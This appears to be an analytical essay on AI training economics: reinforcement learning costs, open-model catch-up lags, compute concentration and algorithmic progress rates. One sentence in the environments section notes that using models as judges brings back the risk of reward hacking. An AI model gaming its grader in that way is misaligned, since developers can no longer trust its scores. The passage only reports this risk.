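If the chips had worked as efficiently as in pretraining, that would have cost about $1 million. Erdil named his figures of 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question as the biggest source of uncertainty, and both were far too high. The real numbers were 32 and 16, so R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers during training, while Erdil's numbers imply 524 million.

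The run used a hundredth of the answers Erdil had assumed, so it should have cost about $10,000. It cost $202,000, or about 20 times as much per answer as he had assumed. Some of the difference is because answers grew well beyond 4,000 tokens late in the run. Most of the rest is probably inefficiency. In pretraining, a chip processes many tokens of a text at once, but a model has to write an answer one token at a time. MiniMax's researchers say this is often the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Erdil overestimated the number of answers and underestimated the cost of each, so his errors partly cancelled out.

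The same correction applies to reinforcement learning's share of compute. Erdil's FLOP figure is about 18% of V3's pretraining compute. With the settings that DeepSeek later published, the share is less than 1% of the arithmetic but 3.8% of the chip time. Chip time is the better guide to cost because a developer pays for a chip whether or not it is busy.

MiniMax reported a similar cost. Its reinforcement learning for M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $534,700 in chip rental. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as were used to train R1-Zero.

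MiniMax's figure excludes the larger expense of continuing to pretrain its base model before the reinforcement learning. The company trained the model on another 7.5 trillion tokens and raised the share of science, code, books and reasoning material to 70%. The model uses 45.9 billion parameters per token, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is over 60% of the compute used for V3's entire pretraining, and would have cost more than $3 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation.

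Neither company's figure includes salaries, failed attempts or preparatory experiments. DeepSeek, for example, first tried the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at MiniMax and at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). A first reasoning model probably cost several times the published figure. But even five times R1's $294,000 is about $1.5 million, much less than the $5.3 million for V3's pretraining.

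### Replications on a small budget

University groups could test the method because Alibaba and others had released small base models. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 3 billion parameters, for less than $30. They trained it to play a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, much as R1-Zero had, but it learned only this game.

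In March 2025, a group in Singapore released Oat-Zero, a set of models trained on mathematics with a simplified version of GRPO. The version with 7 billion parameters took 27 hours to train on eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or 216 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $430. It solved 43.3% of the AIME problems. R1-Zero solved 77.9%, but it had almost 100 times as many parameters and took nearly 470 times as many GPU-hours to train.

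*DeepSearch* (2025) gives scores for an even smaller Oat-Zero model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Training raised its AIME score from 8.3% to 20.0%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 29.1% to 36.9%. Alibaba's own finished version of the same base model averaged 36.4%. So a small academic team could match a large company's work on a small model, but the model was still far behind the frontier even in mathematics, the subject it was trained for.

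More training improved results but cost more. Nvidia's ProRL run, also on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $32,000 at the same rate. The starting model had already been trained on R1's outputs, and the run raised its average mathematics score from 49.5% to 60.1%.

### From answers to environments

The first R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version because they thought an environment for training a model to use tools would not be hard to build.

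An environment is a simulated workplace. It might contain a software project with a bug or a mock company database, along with the tools the model needs and a grader that scores the result. The model acts, sees what happens, and acts again, sometimes for hours. Developers call a model that works this way an agent. MiniMax was already training M1 in such environments in June 2025. It had the model work on real software problems, each in an isolated computer (a sandbox), and based the reward on what happened when the resulting code ran. By December 2025, DeepSeek had built a system that generated such tasks in bulk. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the system produced more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts.

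A math problem for reinforcement learning consists of a question and an answer, and one program can check answers to thousands of problems. An environment needs working software that resets to the same starting state before every attempt and can run in many copies at once. The grader must accept every good solution, including ones its builders did not think of, and reject results that only look right. Developers have to repeat much of this work for each new kind of task.

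*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) shows what this involves even in a small experiment. The models had to plan trips that met a traveler's requirements, and they could call tools up to 60 times in each attempt. The finished plans were ordinary text, so a much larger model had to convert each one into a structured form before a program could check whether it made sense and met the requirements. The standard training run went through 1,000 artificial tasks five times, with eight attempts at each task every time. This required 40,000 attempts, as many conversions by the larger model, and up to 2.4 million tool calls. Before reinforcement learning could start, the researchers also needed examples of successful planning for fine-tuning. They had a DeepSeek model try 5,000 cases, and only 1,198 of its attempts were good enough to use.

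Testing answers also takes time. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had needed a five-minute software test, the tests would have taken about 444,000 hours of computer time. To finish within the 198 hours of the actual run, DeepSeek would have needed more than 2,200 sandboxes running continuously. Sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors, which are cheaper than AI chips, but the AI chips may sit idle while they wait for a score. Large developers now build special systems to manage this testing. *Sandman* (2026) describes one such sandbox service, and DeepSeek has published a paper about its own service.

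Some work has no quick test. Epoch AI gives the example of video editing, where judging an edit requires an expensive human opinion. MiniMax used other models as judges for tasks such as creative writing, but this brings back the risk of reward hacking.

These costs have not confined agent training to the richest companies. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of open-weight models from November 2026, the largest of which scored higher than one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use and higher than two versions on a simulated banking task. GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, and the open model was clearly weaker than the closed ones on expert-level science. But its results were strongest on tasks that require environments.

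### A growing share of compute

Reinforcement learning's share of the budget has also grown. For R1-Zero, it used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Eleven months later, DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 as on pretraining it. Post-training also includes some fine-tuning, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the increase is too large for fine-tuning alone to explain. Any developer able to train a base model like V3 could afford 10% of its pretraining cost, about $530,000, though building the environments costs extra.

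The leading closed developers don't publish the share of compute they use for RL, but they have increased the amount too. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Some evidence suggests that the early shares of compute used for reinforcement learning were too low. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses experiments with very small models to derive a formula for the best split of training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% of the total for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million, though somewhat higher or lower shares gave nearly the same results. Whether the formula holds for models hundreds of times larger is uncertain, but if it does, even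 DeepSeek-V3.2's training used a smaller share of compute for reinforcement learning than would have been best.

Devoting a larger share of training compute to reinforcement learning doesn't make up for using less compute in total. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but had less world knowledge than leading closed models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The company attributed this knowledge gap to using less training compute overall.

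## The view that rising costs will separate developers

DeepSeek attributed V3.2's weaker knowledge to using less training compute than the leading closed developers. Amodei had argued in January 2025 that differences in compute would soon determine which companies could make the best reasoning models. R1 did not change his mind, because he thought a cheap new method would put developers at a similar level only briefly.

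### Why a new method is cheap at first

Amodei starts from scaling laws, under which each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar gain in capability. He also notes that new methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given capability. He says leading developers regularly find efficiency improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and very occasionally tenfold.

Amodei argues that companies will spend the money they save through efficiency on stronger models. A developer that planned to spend $10 million and finds a twofold efficiency improvement still spends $10 million, and gets a model that would have cost $20 million. A poorer developer therefore can't catch up through efficiency alone if richer ones apply the same improvements to bigger budgets. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1, but The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) recalls that technology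 companies went on to spend even more on AI hardware, which fits this part of the argument.

Amodei also argued that DeepSeek-V3's low training cost fit the existing trend. If costs fall fourfold each year, matching the American models of a year earlier should have cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so even a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. Eight times V3's reported cost of about $6 million is $48 million, which is consistent with his figure of "a few $10M's" for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

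Reinforcement learning was different because developers had only just started spending money on it. According to Amodei, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough to produce huge gains, and R1's cost of $294,000 is within that range. If the scaling law holds, going from $100 million to $1 billion should bring a comparable gain, but it costs an extra $900 million instead of an extra $900,000. Very few companies can afford the larger increase, although almost any company that can train a good base model can afford the smaller one.

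This view assumes that RL keeps improving models as spending rises. In a later interview, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017 in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

### What Amodei predicted

Amodei wrote that the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models would "rapidly" end. He gave no date and did not say how many companies would drop out. If "good" means as good as o1 or R1, he was wrong, since at least nine developers had released reasoning models by June 2025 and many later models are much better than R1. His prediction is more plausible as a claim about the frontier, that only companies able to pay for the next steps would match the best models of the day.

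He did not expect a single winner. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips, but unsure whether China would. He told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. DeepSeek would need far more chips to stay there. According to an online summary of his Dwarkesh interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared AI to cloud computing, where high capital costs favor three or four dominant companies.

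Evans (2026), a technology analyst, observed in July 2026 that the top handful of developers overtake each other every month or two and that none has a lasting lead. Amodei's forecast is about which companies belong to that handful, so close competition within it is not evidence against his forecast.

He told ChinaTalk that an American lead of more than two years over China wasn't feasible. He expected Chinese developers to trail by a year or two, which could happen even if they kept improving quickly.

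R1 was a weak test of Amodei's view because DeepSeek was not short of chips by the standards of the time. It reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the major American developers had only two or three times as many, and he expected the gap to become much larger with the next generation of data centers.

He had reasons to want this conclusion to be true. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American restrictions on chip exports to China, which he had called for a few weeks earlier. If developers could reach the frontier with few chips, those restrictions would achieve little, and Anthropic would find it harder to justify its spending to investors. These interests are a reason to check his figures, many of which are guesses, but they don't make his argument wrong.

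### When the prediction became testable

Amodei said that companies were working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold steps. OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3 was more than tenfold, and the two releases were four months apart. If each step took three to five months, the leaders would reach $1 billion in 9 to 15 months, between late October 2025 and late April 2026. Starting from R1's actual cost would take about three and a half steps, which moves the later date to July 2026.

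Amodei expected the close results of early 2025, so they can't count against his view, but results from 2026 can if the leaders did increase their spending on this scale. None of them has published what it spends on RL for a single model, but Anthropic at least could have afforded it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* draws on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. The article estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $1.2 billion of compute in the first half of 2025 and $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A $1 billion RL run would have used about a sixth of the 2026 amount.

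The published figures for followers are far smaller. This stage cost about half a million dollars for MiniMax's M1 in mid-2025, and probably at least as much for DeepSeek-V3.2 that December. These amounts cover chip time for single models, while Anthropic's figures cover the whole company, so the ratio between them means little. But two well-known followers were apparently still spending less than $1 million or so on this stage when, by Amodei's reasoning, the leaders should have been spending hundreds of millions.

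### Where the chips are

The best evidence for Amodei's view is the concentration of computing capacity in the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated the site's power capacity from that, and inferred the number of chips. It reports computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table compares Horinger with the world's largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

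| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per $1 million | 13 | 31 |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, for 18% of the cost. Colossus 2 has kept growing. By the end of November, Epoch AI put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger has 5.5% of that. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on Epoch's analysis, explains that China's bottleneck is chips, not electricity. With the same power supply, a leading Chinese site would have only 40% of the computing capacity of an American one.

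Epoch AI lists a Google site at Papillion, Nebraska, as the largest in the world in early August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026.

But comparing single sites exaggerates China's disadvantage, because Chinese developers can use many sites, including foreign ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, the total was 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and should reach 8.8 million in 2027. Horinger has less than 2% of the 2026 total. Even so, the five largest American sites on Epoch's list together have about 4.85 million, slightly more than the institute's 2026 total for China.

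The institute puts the American advantage in training compute at about sixteenfold. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei says, a follower whose compute never grew would need two years to close that gap. If its compute also grew as fast as the institute expects China's to, it would need about 16 months. But the institute finds that Chinese models trail by only about 6.5 months, so the compute advantage has so far produced a much smaller lead than Amodei's numbers imply. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's explanation that the compute advantage alone would give a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers win back roughly half of it by training on the outputs of American models.

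### Spending commitments

American companies also spend far more. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five of them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for China's Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The ratio is 7.5 to one, but it may not be rising. According to some analyses, the Chinese companies' investment is growing by more than 80% a year and the American companies' by 76%.

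Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centers through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about as much as Goldman expected the four Chinese companies to invest in total in 2026, and more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

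An earlier version of the prospectus put the commitments at $518 billion or more. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of that sum either could not be cancelled or was owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. A company that signs such contracts must believe that compute will decide the competition, so Amodei's argument is not just a way to promote export controls. Anthropic could still be wrong, and the mistake would cost it an enormous amount of money.

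Independent analysts at Epoch AI reached similar conclusions in 2026, calling compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. A more efficient method helps a developer with less compute catch up only if it helps that developer more than its rivals. Developers with more compute can also run more experiments, which use most of AI companies' research and development compute. Epoch thought efficiency probably couldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but did not rule it out.

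### Rich developers that fell behind

Heavy spending has not guaranteed a leading model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred its Gemini models for coding, and Google DeepMind's engineers reportedly preferred Claude. In July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late because it was missing performance targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Meta, which owns one of the five largest sites, also had a setback with Llama 4 in 2025.

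SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2 and makes the Grok models, also rents capacity there to Anthropic, a direct competitor. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

The usual reply is that compute may be necessary but not sufficient. On this view, a developer also needs good researchers, data and decisions, so some rich companies will fail, but no poor one will reach the frontier. The cases of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are consistent with this version of the claim. A developer with few chips and one of the best models in the world would be a counterexample.

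Moonshot came closest to the frontier in July 2026. Days after SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", Moonshot, with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that a very talented small team had made up for much of its compute deficit. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot's deficit may have been smaller than it looked. K3 was also not much cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, at $0.94 per task against $1.04. K3 did not reach the frontier, but it weakens the case that followers with less compute must fall far behind.

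More compute helps developers build better models, but good models also bring in the money that buys chips. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company says demand exceeded its computing capacity throughout that time. Many of its largest computing contracts came after much of that growth. Some of today's concentration of compute is therefore a result of success rather than a cause of it. A follower with a very good model could attract money and rent chips in the same way, unless export controls stopped it.

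## The view that followers will keep catching up

To match a leader, a follower needs chips, money and the knowledge of how to use them, and it can learn much of that knowledge from the leader. On this view, the inventor of a method leads only until others work out what it did. Cloutier and colleagues write in their SemiAnalysis study that "nothing stays secret forever."

Copying costs less than inventing because the inventor also pays for the experiments that fail. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider just behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. Followers can draft through distillation, and they also learn from researchers' blog posts, conversations at parties, and secrets stolen by spies. A follower can also wait for prices to fall. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest reinforcement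 learning environments, which often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. If one of two otherwise identical developers waits and pays a tenth of the price, it gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else.

According to this argument, followers can keep catching up without becoming as rich as the leaders, but only if methods spread about as fast as the leaders invent them. Past catch-ups give some idea of whether methods spread that fast.

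### Three eras

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agents (from 2025). They use different benchmarks for each era because benchmarks become less informative as models improve.

In each era they compared leading closed models with leading open ones. They admit the choice of models was subjective but say it reflects expert consensus, and they tested both candidates where experts disagreed. They chose the benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity". For early scaling, they used school math problems, short programming tasks, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The reasoning benchmarks included the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that has known errors but no close substitute. For agents, they used command-line work, web research, banking tasks and software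 engineering, and preferred recent tests that models were less likely to have memorized.

They ran most of the tests themselves, serving the open models with the software and hardware of the time. They then rescaled the results so that the best in each era counted as 100, and averaged the benchmarks with equal weight.

At the start of the early scaling era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. At the start of the reasoning era, the gap between o1 and DeepSeek's R1 was only 12.1 points. In both comparisons, the open model came out between four and five months after the closed one. But the scores come from different tests with different scales, so the second gap in capability was not necessarily a third the size of the first.

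The study gives closing times for the last two eras, meaning the time it took an open model to match the closed model that began the era. Release dates put the first at 16.7 months. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers on 1 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 86, on 23 July 2024.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.7 months |
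| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, updated version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Matching the model that began an era is easier than reaching the frontier. When Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 9.5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 95.5 on the same scale. DeepSeek-V3 nearly closed that gap in December 2024 with a score of 94.1, partly because OpenAI had designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. By then OpenAI had also released o1-preview and was moving on from the kind of model DeepSeek had caught up with.

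### Does the time halve each era?

Cloutier and colleagues say that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era, and call the trend "remarkably consistent". The lags of 16.7, 8.5 and 4.8 months fit that description well. But there are only three of them, and the fit depends on which model's release the lag is measured from.

The agent era shows this most clearly. The study starts this era with Claude Opus 4.5 because experts found that model reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on the study's own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the closing time is six months, which is about 30% shorter than in the reasoning era rather than nearly 50% shorter. The study also dates Anthropic's success with agents to the general release of its programming tool Claude Code in May 2025, so followers could have been studying agents for half a year before Opus 4.5 came out.

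The other eras have the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 took 7.4 months to match GPT-4o, which is less than the 8.5 months for reasoning. If we count from the release of the full o1 in December 2024 instead of the preview, the updated R1 took 5.4 months to match it. So another defensible choice of models gives lags of 7.4, 5.4 and 6 months, with no clear trend.

Leaders have also sped up. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the early scaling era to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agent era. Dividing the closing times by these intervals gives about 2.4 releases for early scaling, 2.2 for reasoning and between 2.9 and 3.6 for agents. By this measure, followers are not catching up any faster, because although they now match a given model in less time, leaders release at least as many new models in that time as before.

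Other measurements of the lag don't show it halving either. Epoch AI at one point put the average lag for open-weight models at three months, compared with four months since January 2026. The newsletter Interconnects describes a steady gap of about six months.

Cloutier and colleagues are unsure what their own scores mean. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their agent tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can build training environments that resemble public benchmarks. If followers build such environments more than leaders do, the estimated times for followers to close the gap on agent tasks are too short.

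They also consider whether longer safety testing by the leaders makes followers look faster than they are. They reply that such delays are not new, and estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days between finishing Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and releasing Fable, compared with 218 days for GPT-4. This is a reasonable defense of the trend, but the study doesn't measure catch-up time starting from either model, so the comparison is little help in judging how long followers took to close the gaps it does measure.

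The halving claim is therefore weak, and extending it soon gives implausible results, since two more halvings from 4.8 months would give a closing time of five weeks. The evidence for the simpler claim is much better. In all three eras, an open-weight developer matched the model that began the era, and since 2024 this has taken no more than nine months.

### Falling compute requirements

Followers can catch up with less compute partly because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount they need. Suppose the training compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, and a follower has 1/R as much compute as the leader. If the follower's compute stays constant and it learns the new methods, it will reach the leader's present level after

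ln R / ln g years.

With R = 16, the American advantage that the Institute for Progress estimated, the time depends heavily on the rate of progress:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 24 months |
| 6-fold | 19 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months |

Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was fourfold a year. If it is 60-fold, the leader's chips give it a lead of only eight months, which is close to the measured lag of Chinese developers. The argument therefore depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

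### Sixfold or 60-fold

Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of sixfold a year. They suppose that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

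A small change in k changes this result a lot. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ so much. Their full range is from no progress to a 50-fold yearly fall.

The higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis starts with the first model to reach a given level of capability, such as a score of 30 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. It then adds each later model that reached the same level with less training compute than any before it, and fits a line through these models to measure how fast the requirement fell. Repeating this for a range of levels, with models from 2023 to 2025, gives a median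 reduction of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. At 60-fold, the compute needed halves every two months.

Two Alibaba models illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. That works out to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year in the training compute needed for the same performance. But the newer model is a reasoning model that writes far more text per answer and costs more to run, so the extra compute used for inference offsets some of the saving in training.

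A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that a few wasteful models produced the high figure. The critic said that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used so much compute, so inefficiently, to reach their scores that almost any later model would look like a huge improvement. The author reran the analysis without both models. The weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then accepted that the objection was wrong as stated, but still thought the estimate too high, because later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and to save training compute by using more at inference.

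The average is still unreliable for a related reason. At one capability level, a score of 45, the method gives an implausible fall of almost 30,000-fold a year. Excluding that level alone lowers the average from 60-fold to about 25-fold. The median is much less sensitive to such results, so it is the better figure to use.

Most of the remaining difference comes from what the two studies set out to measure. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much methods had improved, so they left out models they knew were distilled from stronger ones. MIRI included those models because it wanted to know how soon anyone could reach an existing capability more cheaply, by any means. When Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same direct method in an appendix, they got a median of about tenfold, though they considered it unreliable.

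The broader measure is the relevant one for a follower, and a rate between ten- and 20-fold a year seems most likely. The MIRI author and the critic made similar forecasts, although they at first disagreed strongly about the method. The MIRI author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range from two to 200. The critic was asked to predict the minimum compute needed by September 2026 to match a particular DeepSeek model, and gave a figure that implies about 13-fold.

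But the broader measure can't fully explain why followers catch up, because it partly measures the catching up itself. If followers distill a leader's models, the compute they need falls quickly, and that fall appears in the data as algorithmic progress. This progress would slow if leaders prevented distillation or stopped releasing better models to learn from.

New methods may also help the follower less than the leader. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements save more compute at larger scales. In Davidson's hypothetical example, an architecture that uses only part of the network for each token saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer with few chips could read about such a method and gain little from it.

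Rivals also can't get some of the improvements just by reading about them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. A follower can buy some of that data, or generate something similar with a leader's model, but a published description of good data is much less useful than the data itself.

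### Training runs smaller than expected

Outsiders have had to guess how much compute the leading closed developers use for each model. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress.

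Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that outsiders generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that some models had used far less than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on the remarks, adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. The company has asked for large developers' models to be regulated from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, a change it expects to affect it more than most others. It would have little reason to ask for this if it were exaggerating its efficiency.

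The limit of 10²⁶ operations is about 29 times the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and would cost about $160 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation. Reinforcement learning is several times more expensive per operation, so a Claude model could cost much more. A model under the limit could therefore have used hundreds of millions of dollars of reinforcement learning, but probably not the several billion that Amodei expected leaders to reach. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and some of the others may have used much more compute.

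Many more companies can afford a training run of this size than a run costing billions, and followers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek could plausibly be among them. They would still need compute for experiments, and McCandlish stressed that it remains an important foundation of AI research.

The same disclosure implies that catching up is harder for followers that don't know Anthropic's methods. Suppose a follower's methods are a year old and methods at the frontier become six times as efficient each year. The follower would then need 6 × 10²⁶ operations to match a Claude model that took 10²⁶, which would cost more than $900 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation. The less compute explains the leaders' results, the more their unpublished methods must explain, and followers can't rent those methods as they can compute.

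Anthropic evidently thinks that its competitors haven't yet worked out everything it does. It let METR examine its internal data on the speed of its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

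OpenAI's lead in reasoning did not last long despite its secrecy, but OpenAI had announced the central idea. Many smaller, unannounced improvements would be harder for competitors to reconstruct.

Even a rich developer may need much longer to get the full benefit of a method than to produce its first version. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, but its progress did not speed up similarly until late that year. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, and that Anthropic began using it at that scale about a year after OpenAI. The timing fits, though the data are sparse. Many people instead attribute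 Anthropic's acceleration to the help its researchers were getting from AI coding agents.

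## The view that a leader's own AI will widen its lead

Anthropic's researchers work with Claude models that no other company can use yet. If those models speed up research on their successors, Anthropic will reach the next generation sooner and can use it to work even faster. Competitors that started only slightly behind would fall further behind with each generation. Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage once AI systems help make smarter AI systems.

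On this view, a developer's own models would increase its lead, whether that lead came from more chips, a lucky discovery or a few months' head start. Some executives say the industry is paying for this prospect. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the industry's trillion-dollar investment as a bet on AI that makes better AI, and admitted that current revenue can't justify it.

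The complete form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without people. The leading developers say they have not reached it. But a lead could still grow if researchers who have the best model work faster than those who don't.

### When a lead grows

Suppose two developers have been improving at the same rate, and the leader's research then becomes 1.5 times as fast. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as the follower makes in 18 months, so its lead grows by six months, measured at the follower's pace.

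The table shows this calculation for a follower that starts 7 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is six months of progress at the recent rate. A speed of 1 means that recent rate, 14 points a year. The last three columns give the position a year later.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap in points | Lag | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
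| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 1 | 14 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1 | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 4 months | 4 months |

If only the leader speeds up, the lag (the time since the leader was at the follower's present level) understates how much the gap in points has grown. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap triples but the lag rises only from six months to nine. If both developers speed up equally, the gap in points stays the same and the lag gets shorter.

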